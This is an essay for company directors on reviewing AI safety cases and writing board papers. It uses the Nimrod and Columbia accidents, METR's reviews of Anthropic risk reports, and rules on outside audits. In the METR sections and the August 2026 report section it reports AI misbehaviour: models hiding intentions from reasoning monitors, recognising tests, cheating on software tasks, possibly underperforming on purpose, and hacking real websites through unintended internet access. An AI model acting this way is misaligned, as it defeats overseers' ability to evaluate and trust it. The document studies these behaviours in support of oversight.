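A director learns much more from a team that tried and failed to prove the model dangerous than from a safety case, even if the case is honest and a hundred pages long.

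### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009, concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot pipe that carried air from the engines, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

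BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems did the first two phases and the project team did the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, all of them assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

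The case rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning unlikely to happen to even one aircraft during the fleet's life, but the fleet had about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. The case also treated the pipe as hot only while the engines were starting, although crews used it in flight too. A reviewer could have found the first mistake by checking the maintenance records and the second by asking anyone who flew the aircraft.

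Several people then had a chance to stop the case and did not:

- BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. At a meeting in 2004 to hand over its work, it did not tell the ministry how many there were.
- QinetiQ supported the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
- The ministry's project team had given the job of managing the case to a relatively junior person. It accepted BAE's work, classified the remaining hazards itself and rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as "tolerable".

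Each organisation could believe another had done the checking. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

### Faults in the method and faults in its use

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind authors what they should be looking for. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the safety of computer systems, accept that confirmation bias is a danger. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask authors and reviewers to search for defeaters, the recorded reasons for doubt described in the previous section.

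Defenders of safety cases can also reply that the alternatives have failed in similar ways. American regulators certify airliners mainly against detailed rules, and they approved the Boeing 737 MAX under that system. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of a research paper on auditing AI companies, cites the aircraft as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

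Most of the Nimrod faults came from how people used the method, and no format can protect people who do not read the document. But Leveson is right that writing a safety case pushes people towards one conclusion, and the case contains no correction for this unless somebody adds one.

| Fault in the Nimrod case | Method or use | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Authors set out to confirm that the aircraft was safe | Method | Someone with the task of showing that it was dangerous |
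| Authors called leaks improbable without checking the records | Use | A reviewer with access to the raw data |
| The manufacturer did not reveal how many hazards were open | Use | A list of open hazards that goes to whoever decides |
| The adviser approved reports it had not read | Use | A signed statement of what the reviewer examined |

Leveson's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. Serious accidents are rare and companies differ in many ways, so nobody can easily compare those that write safety cases with those that do not. A board that asks for a safety case relies on a plausible argument and on the experience of other industries.

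### A review procedure

Suppose the board of the developer in the earlier example wants the safety case for its new model reviewed before its June vote. The procedure below deals with both kinds of fault.

The author, the reviewer and the decision-maker should be separate, though who makes the final decision varies between developers. The reviewer should not report to the author's manager or earn a bonus if the model goes on sale. An employee from another team knows the company's systems and can get answers quickly, while an outsider finds it easier to be blunt. A company that can afford both should use both and let the outsider read the employee's review.

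**2. The reviewer should see the raw evidence.** This includes test logs, failed runs, incident reports and the exact wording of any staff survey. A reviewer who sees only the safety case can check whether its argument is consistent, but the Nimrod safety case could have passed that check. Its figure for fuel leaks looked wrong only to someone who knew the real one.

The board or its committee commissions a case for danger, in which a small team makes the best argument it can that the model is not safe enough. To test the biology claims, two researchers might spend three weeks with a copy of the model that has no filters. They would describe the most plausible route to a mass killing, the evidence for it, and which claims in the safety case would have to be false for it to succeed. Directors can then compare the arguments for and against the same claim.

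This step can become a formality. People will discount what the team writes if they know it is only playing a part, and a team that has to find danger may exaggerate it. Both problems shrink if the team may report that it tried and failed to make a convincing case that there is a danger, which is useful to know, as the arithmetic above showed.

**4. Record what remains unresolved.** The reviewer, not the author, should decide whether the author has answered a defeater. If the reviewer raises 40 defeaters and the author answers 37, the board needs to know which claims the other three affect. Anyone who still disagrees at the end should be able to add a signed dissent. The next section covers how to present it in the board's paper.

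**5. The board should receive the reviewer's view unedited by the author.** The author can correct factual errors in a draft and write a separate reply. If the reviewer changes their mind after seeing new evidence, the company should also keep the earlier version so directors can see what changed.

Three outside reviews of Anthropic's reports, described below, took three to ten weeks. The pack goes out a week before the meeting, so a review of similar length would have to start four to eleven weeks before the board votes, when staff may still be testing the model. The developer can let the reviewer start with the structure of the argument and consider test results as they arrive.

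### When Anthropic must have an outside review

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. Either the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare on its own that the public version leaves out such information, but Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable.

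A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is accelerating dramatically. Dramatic acceleration broadly means that progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and that automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

This wording became important in November 2026. METR, the non-profit evaluator, had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before and attributed much of the speedup to AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the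 threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic could reasonably disagree, because METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, and the low end is well short of double. Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. But an outside finding does not trigger the review by itself, so a company that is slow to conclude that it has crossed the threshold also delays its duty to let outsiders check its report.

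The Trust can avoid this problem by asking for a review at any time, a power it has had since Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026. It had not used it for the August 2026 risk report, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought it should next time.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but has to consult the board and obtain the Trust's approval. They must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. Their organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not be close relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers answer four questions:

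- Does the report contain enough information to assess the risks?
- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
- Does the reviewer disagree with any key claim, and why?
- What would reduce the risks further?

They also judge whether the company had good reasons for what it removed from the public version.

Where marginal risk plays a major role and the board has to approve the report, the directors could vote before they have read the review. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. If the board receives a report on 1 June, the reviewers may not have it until 8 June and may not publish until 8 July. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board votes, and may later require this, but for now directors who want to wait for the review have to ask for the delay themselves.

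### What METR found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, although the policy did not require these reviews. Two of them, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to cause a later catastrophe. The 2026 review covers Claude Opus 4.6. The third review, mentioned earlier, deals with the risk that a model could automate research.

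| Report under review | Length of review | METR's main objection | Changes after METR's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Tests might not reveal a model that had learned to hide its aims | Issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | The model may have recognised tests, and little evidence limited what it could do | METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
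| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | A staff survey could not support the conclusion | METR dropped 1 significant and 1 minor issue, expecting Anthropic to revise the report |

METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. It disagreed more often about whether Anthropic had shown this.

In the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. One concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which staff read for signs of bad intentions. A model that is punished in training for writing down such intentions may learn to leave them out without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. A reviewer who had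 accepted the first answer would have missed the problem, even if Anthropic gave it in good faith.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether they gave the same account. It managed to interview only one. That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's, but a single volunteer provides little reassurance. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

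For the second review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, and responded to more than two dozen questions. METR was still unsure about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. If the model could tell that a situation was artificial, its good behaviour there meant little. METR had also seen the model cheat on software tasks more often than its predecessor did, though it had not compared the two rigorously. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, a programming tool, up from 10%.

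### The survey of sixteen

The third review shows why raw evidence matters. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to reveal the limits of Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

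METR saw the questions and learned how Anthropic had followed up. Five of the 16 respondents had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then counted all five as negative, although one had never directly answered the question. METR asked for a correction and expected Anthropic to make one.

The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. According to the form, the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and knowing this may have encouraged some staff to give the reassuring answer. METR found no sign that anyone was strongly pressured in the follow-up conversations, but it had seen only summaries of them.

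METR writes in the summary of its original review (2026) that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating research in an important field.

METR's second review relied partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Directors who have to decide before a release do not have that evidence. If METR had judged the same documents before release, it might have reached a different conclusion.

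A clean record can also mislead, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did. Such a record is fairly good evidence that a model cannot do something conspicuous, such as run a research laboratory, because thousands of users would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against rare or hidden harm.

### What the reviews left out

The risk has not necessarily fallen when METR drops an objection. Anthropic revised its reports without changing the model. Some revisions clarified the argument or added evidence, which helps a reader judge it, but a director should ask separately whether the company changed any safeguard.

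In the third review, METR examined only one part of the February 2026 report, which did not include the sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and it downgraded its own February safety verdict, as The Next Web reported. An outside reviewer of the biology sections might not have found the gap in the filters. But a director who knew only that METR had reviewed the report could easily have assumed that someone had checked those sections.

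METR reviewed another risk report later in 2026 and again questioned the method while agreeing that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

In these reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had built. METR has also tried assessing the risk itself, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the dangers from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is closer to what Leveson wants, because the outsider decides which dangers to look for. But it requires more time and access than commenting on a finished document, and the companies have to agree to take part.

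### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research, and it could lose that access if it wrote a harsh review. Still, METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is a good sign that it does not simply write what the company wants.

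Anthropic could have blocked the second and third reviews. If a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed, and these may be the more favorable ones. This problem was limited because METR could tell the public throughout that it was working on a review, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. The company's edits were also small. METR reworded one minor point in the second review, and Anthropic removed nothing from the third.

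OpenAI had a similar arrangement in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) found that OpenAI's outside testers could publish freely about a model that was already on sale, but needed approval to publish findings from pre-release testing. A board needs those pre-release findings most, and a company can show them to its directors in full even if it has good reasons to keep them from the public.

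In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto for a new arrangement, in which six METR researchers work with nearly the same access as its own risk staff. They have company laptops, desks in the office and permission to question employees. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out three levels of outside evaluator:

- At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological threats, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
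- Evaluators in the middle receive more information and can publish without approval.
- At the top, where METR is so far alone, they also have access like an employee's.

Anthropic can still make METR remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. The company does not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of its models' architecture. The last exclusion could matter for safety. In its first review, METR asked whether the model did a lot of computing between the words it produced, because nobody would be able to read any reasoning it did there. A reviewer who cannot see the architecture has to trust the company's answer to that question.

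Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the flow of documents and leave some things unreviewed. Krell's firm sells security services, but his objection is reasonable. The six can partly meet it by focusing on a few claims that the safety argument depends on and publishing a list of what they did not examine.

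Giving a reviewer deep access does not let outsiders check the review. METR's November study began before this arrangement, and Anthropic removed much from the public version, including some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. A director is better placed than the public because she can ask for the full version.

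### Audits and the law

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules or whether its systems are safe enough. A company that followed its rules may still have systems that are not safe enough. Anthropic has an outside party review about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This review does not judge the results, so a company that bases a conclusion on a weak survey still complies if its policy allows that.

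The White House Accord of September 2026 asks companies to hire outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. Directors of a company covered by that law should find out whether their auditor will test the safety argument itself or only check whether the company followed its published framework. If the auditor will only check compliance with the framework, the board still needs a separate review of each important safety case.

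Britain has no such law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's rules on AI safety. They include the lack of independent verification of developers' claims and the absence of safety evidence before release. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but only with the developers' consent. It has no guaranteed access to models before release, and nobody has to act if its assessment differs from the developer's.

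Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament. Under its proposals:

- Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept.
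- Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access.
- These systems would need a safety assessment, with independent scrutiny, before release.
- A significant change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.
- A new regulator, separate from the Institute, could demand independent verification, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service.

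The government does not have to accept these recommendations. In December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risk. He also offered companies the Institute's help with evaluating their models, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains, but they can decline it.

If Parliament adopted the proposals, boards would probably receive better evidence, because managers would have to prepare it for a regulator. But the regulator's approval could reassure directors, as QinetiQ's support reassured the Ministry of Defence, and make them less careful. They would still have to ask what the regulator had read.

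### A checklist for directors

A director can put most of these questions to the reviewer in a short conversation, preferably without the author in the room.

1. **Who chose you, and who could end your work?** The answer should not be the author or the author's manager. A reviewer who depends on the company for money or access should say so in the review.
2. **What did you read and test yourself?** Ask for a list. It should include raw results, not only the safety case and summaries of it.
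3. **What did nobody outside the author's team examine?** Every review leaves something out, so "nothing" is a worrying answer.
4. **Who tried to show that the model is dangerous?** Ask how long they had, what access they had and how far they got.
5. **Which of the company's answers turned out to be wrong?** In a long review, the reviewer will normally have caught at least a few mistakes. (A later section discusses planting errors to see whether reviewers find them.)
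6. **Would you reach the same conclusion from the company's evidence alone?** If not, find out what else the reviewer relied on, and whether it will exist on the day of the vote.
7. **What changed because of your review?** Separate changes to the model and its safeguards from changes to the wording.
8. **Which doubts are still open, and which claims do they affect?** The reviewer's list should match the one in the board's papers.
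9. **Did anyone else edit this text?** Ask for the first draft if the author or a senior manager saw it before the board did.
10. **Have you finished?** If not, the board can postpone its vote, or approve only a step that it can undo.

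## Writing the board's decision paper

A reviewed safety case may be more than a hundred pages long, and most directors will vote after reading only a few. Someone has to condense it without removing anything that could change a vote. Board Intelligence and NACD's *Board Packs* (2024) advises authors to keep each paper to ten pages at most, with three to five key messages on the first. (NACD is the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body.)

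### Choosing what to keep

The author can decide what belongs in the paper by asking, for each claim in the safety case, whether the recommendation would change if that claim were false. If it would, the claim belongs in the paper, and it deserves more space the more likely it is to be false. Other claims can stay in the full safety case.

Take the earlier safety case for the model that the board will discuss in June, which rests on five necessary claims. Suppose staff are 99% confident in three of them. They are 85% confident that they have identified every way the model could cause a catastrophe, and 80% confident that their tests bring out everything it can do. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

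1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup> × 0.85 × 0.80 = 34%.

The two weak claims alone would give 32%. The author can therefore cover the three strong claims in a sentence and use the rest of the space for the weak ones, even though the strong claims have the best charts.

### The Columbia slides

A piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Engineers studied whether the damage could endanger the crew and presented their findings to managers on slides eight days after the launch. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

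The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined one of these slides in its 2003 report, with the help of Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. In the slide's title, the engineers wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that their computer model tended to overestimate damage. At the bottom, in small type, they noted that the real impact was far outside the range of the tests. The piece that hit the wing was estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the test pieces. The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for anything from a detail of the tests to damage that could kill the crew. The investigators found it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. They criticised NASA for relying on slides where it needed technical papers.

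Better slides might not have saved the crew. Managers already saw foam strikes as a maintenance problem and turned down requests for photographs of the wing. The slide also dealt with the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, while the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the edge of the wing. But the engineers had found the main weakness in their own evidence, and the slide's layout hid it. The managers in charge of the mission then heard only a short spoken summary.

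An author can avoid this by writing the paper in full sentences and putting the largest gap in the evidence near the top. If managers insist on slides, Board Intelligence and NACD want them detailed enough to make sense without a presenter.

### The decision, the options and the recommendation

The paper should open with a question that directors can answer by voting, such as "Will the board approve the release of this model to the public on 1 July?" If an author writes that the board "is invited to consider progress towards release", directors may not realise they are committing the company to anything.

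The paper should set out the options next. Board Intelligence and NACD think directors should never have to ask whether management considered other options, or doing nothing. The Israeli boards described earlier hardly ever saw a second option, so authors probably won't include others unless someone requires it. For a new model, doing nothing means refusing the release. The author should state the consequences honestly, including lost revenue and the possibility that customers will move to a rival with weaker safeguards. For a delay, the author should explain what the company would learn in the meantime, because if it would learn nothing, the board will face the same vote again when the delay ends.

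Managers can also make their preferred option look good by placing it between two absurd alternatives. To prevent this, the chair can ask who in the company would choose each option, and let that person correct its description. An option that nobody would choose probably does not belong in the paper.

The recommendation should follow immediately, with the main reason for it. This may influence how directors read the rest, but the Israeli directors usually wanted to know what management preferred. A reader who knows the conclusion can also test the evidence against it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) states its conclusion in the opening paragraph, that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

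### Residual risk in words and numbers

People can agree to call a risk "very low" without agreeing on how large it is. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of them, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they approved the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

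In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood sentences from the UN's climate panel. The panel defines "very likely" as at least 90%, for example, and "unlikely" as at most 33%. Readers took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers added the numerical range to each phrase, readers came closer to the intended meaning in all 17 languages in the study.

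Where the numbers appear also matters. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers*, gave 924 people statements that used American intelligence agencies' official vocabulary for probability. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without numbers, and 66% of the time when the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A table of definitions that readers had to click on made little difference, so a glossary at the back of a board pack probably won't help much either.

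None of these volunteers were directors reading about their own company. Directors may take more care, but they can also discuss a paper for an hour without noticing that they understand "unlikely" differently.

The standard vocabularies are also too coarse for catastrophic risks. The climate panel's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, including both 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million. A board needs numbers to tell these apart, preferably with the same denominator. Grimes and Snively (1999), in *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks*, asked 633 women which of two risks was larger. 73% answered correctly when the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, but only 56% did when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112.

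Experts may object that nobody can calculate such a number for an AI model, which is a good reason to give a range and explain that it is a judgement. "Very low" is also a judgement, and directors cannot see how wide a range it covers. Admitting uncertainty may also reduce the board's trust less than managers might fear. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, in which openness about uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of a numerical range.

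### Weak claims and what would reverse the recommendation

For each weak claim, the author should give the best evidence against it as well as the evidence for it. "Our tests may underestimate the model" is too vague to help. A director can do more with "the model may have recognised the tests", because she can ask what staff did about it.

The author should then name a finding that would change management's recommendation. Managers who can't think of one have probably made up their minds regardless of the evidence. Naming one also helps at the meeting, because a director may know that the finding already exists or that staff could look for it within a week.

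### Dissent and the reviewer's view

People who disagree with the recommendation should write their own paragraph, because opponents rarely summarise an argument as well as its supporters do. The paragraph belongs in the main text, because directors who are short of time may not read the appendices. A limit of about 100 words makes dissenters choose their strongest point, and their full argument can stay with the evidence.

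The reviewer also needs space for a short statement that management has not edited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* uses a format that a board paper could copy. For each main claim, METR rates the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information, and states whether it agrees. It labels issues "significant" if they make a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the report's key conclusion, and "critical" if they are severe enough for METR to disagree with that conclusion. These labels let directors see whether an objection should affect their vote.

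Board members also need to know how much the reviewer examined. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose at the start that their review for METR was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### Conditions, expiry and links

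An approval should have an end date, because otherwise it lasts until somebody remembers to withdraw it. It should expire no later than the safety case it relies on, and earlier if important work is unfinished. The conditions for withdrawing it should be events that staff can recognise without debate, such as a test score passing a set limit, which they can check in minutes. Staff will argue about a condition like "if the risk increases materially" when they need to act quickly.

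Finally, the paper should link each important statement to the exact pages that support it, and those pages to the raw results, so that directors can check a sample. They are less likely to do so if every link leads to the first page of a long file. If the evidence fails to support one statement in five, a director who checks five at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement.

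### An invented decision paper

The company, the model and all the figures in this paper are invented. It continues the example of the June board meeting.

**Decision.** Will the board approve the release of Model N on 1 July, and to whom?

The main harm is an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Our objective is to keep the chance of such an event below 1 in 10 million per year.

| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages | Yearly chance of the main harm, in 10 million |
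|---|---|---|---|
| A. Release to the public | $40 million in revenue by September | Highest risk | 20 to 400 |
| B. Release to 300 vetted companies and decide on the public release in September | $10 million in revenue by September; time to finish two studies | A rival may launch first | 0.5 to 10 |
| C. Refuse the release | No risk from customers' use | No revenue; some customers may leave | Close to 0 |

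**Recommendation.** Option B. By September we will have the results of two studies that could change our view of the risk.

**Residual risk.** If our safety argument is right, every option meets our objective. We see a 20% to 40% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case public release would carry a yearly risk of 100 to 1,000 in 10 million. We assume that vetting customers cuts this risk to a fortieth. These figures are the judgement of six staff, and we cannot measure them. Option B could exceed our objective by up to ten times, and a board that approves it accepts this risk until the approval ends.

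**Weak claims.**

1. *We have identified every way the model could cause the main harm.* In April, criminals used another company's model in a type of attack that we had not considered. Our study of it should finish in August.
2. *Our tests bring out everything the model can do.* The model may have recognised the tests and deliberately done badly. We trained a copy on similar questions, and its score hardly rose. This reduces the doubt but does not remove it. Outside testers will try for six weeks to get better results.

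We would change our recommendation to C if the study showed that Model N could help with the new attack. We would change it to A if the study ruled this out and the outside testers could not get more than 38% on the laboratory test.

**Dissent by the head of biosecurity.** I would not release the model to anyone until the study is finished. We vet companies, and some have more than 10,000 employees whom we have not checked. I also doubt we will resist pressure for a public release in September if the study is late.

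**Reviewer's view.** I spent five weeks on the safety case and read the raw test logs. I support option B. Both weak claims have significant problems, and the company's evidence does not persuade me to support option A. I did not examine the security of the company's computers.

**Conditions.** The approval ends, and staff close outside access within 24 hours, if either of these happens:

- anyone gets more than 55% out of the model on the laboratory test
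- the study finds that the model could help with the new attack.

**Expiry.** 30 September, unless the board renews the approval.

**Evidence.** Safety case, pages 12–31 (weak claim 1) and 58–77 (weak claim 2); test logs; full dissent; full review.

### A poor paragraph and its repair

The author of this paper might first have written the paragraph on residual risk like this:

> After extensive testing, we think the model is unlikely to give malicious actors significant uplift. We are still somewhat uncertain about whether the model can tell when it is being tested and about new threats, but our layered mitigations are robust and we are comfortable with the risk that remains.

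The poor version contains nothing clearly false, but a director could take "unlikely" to mean 5% or 40%, and cannot tell how many people might die. "Significant uplift" is jargon for help that makes a real difference, and "significant" has the same flaw here as on the Columbia slide. "Evaluation awareness" means that the model may recognise when it is being tested. The poor version mentions this possibility and the new type of attack only in passing, although either could make the whole safety argument fail.

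The author repaired the paragraph by naming the harm, giving a range for its probability and explaining who had estimated it. The author also moved the doubts to their own paragraph, with the evidence for each. The most important change is the sentence about the objective, which makes clear that the recommended option could miss the company's own target by a factor of ten. In the poor version, managers are comfortable with the risk, and directors might not notice that they are being asked to accept it.

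### Anthropic's August 2026 report as a board paper

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). A director would need about six to nine hours to read it. The February report was a little over 100 pages.

Anthropic's conclusions are easy to find because it summarises them in about four pages, starting on page 9. Its longest argument, on models that pursue harmful aims of their own, takes up much of the rest. It consists of eight main claims, followed by a list of limitations on page 67 and an overall assessment on page 71.

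One of these claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do much harm without staff noticing. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic concedes, in a section starting on page 74, that several other claims would fail if this one were false. That concession would belong on the first page of a board paper.

The report's argument about harmful aims leads to a risk rating, and its table of contents lists no section that compares releasing a model with delaying or withholding it. Anthropic had made such a choice. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release a model it calls Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. Directors judging that choice would want to know what the company gave up by keeping the model for internal use, and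 which risks remained.

In February, Anthropic said its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but it uses "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely" for the main claims of the August argument. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that its models have harmful aims that are severe, widespread and unknown to the company. If they do have such aims, it thinks a catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be prevented.

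A relaxed reader might take these to mean 1% and 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance that such aims exist and nothing stops the harm. A worried reader might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5%, or 18 times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and Anthropic may mean a far smaller figure than either.

Anthropic deals openly with doubts about its own argument. Its claims would support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with this rating but rejects the claim that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. He also doubts that its staff would notice a misbehaving model. In 141,006 test runs, models had unintended access to the internet, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, after similar events at OpenAI. A director would want to see that fact beside any claim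 that relies on staff noticing misbehaviour.

Comparing the August report with February's takes some work. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts four risk ratings. The ratings for models with harmful aims and for known types of chemical and biological weapons rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also corrected February's weapons rating because of the gap in its filters. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its best tests had become too easy.

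Anthropic also changed some of the definitions and lists these changes from page 13. The threshold for new types of biological weapons used to cover models that significantly help attackers. It now covers only models that can replace scarce human experts, as an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), points out. A board paper should show the new result under both the old and new definitions, because otherwise a rating can stay the same while the risk rises.

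A director who relied on the report's August rating for automated research would also have been out of date within three months. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that it might be approaching its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

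Blaming Anthropic for all of this would be unfair. The report also has to serve researchers who want to check its reasoning, and they couldn't do that with a four-page version. Mowshowitz, who criticises many of its arguments, was glad that the company had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. Anthropic also doesn't normally have to ask its directors to vote on the report. When it does, they will need a short paper at the front of these 186 pages.

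### OpenAI's GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is about 60 pages long, but a director can learn what the company has decided, and how weak the evidence is, from a couple of sentences in the introduction. OpenAI says there that it is treating its main GPT-5 model as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it has no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

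OpenAI also presents many of the results alongside those of earlier models, so readers can see what has changed. It acknowledges that people may find new ways around the safeguards after release, and explains why it accepts that risk. In a board paper, this would be the paragraph on residual risk.

In the system card, OpenAI does not estimate the overall risk or discuss delaying or refusing the release. The company had already released the model by the time the public could read the card. A director would learn more about individual tests from the system card than from Anthropic's report, but less about how the evidence supports a conclusion.

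### How a summary can steer the board

Whoever writes the summary can influence the vote without writing anything false, by choosing which results to quote. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, for example, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, the company's best public model. Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of progress. On a test of whether a model can replace the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An author could quote the index to reassure the board or the research test to worry it.

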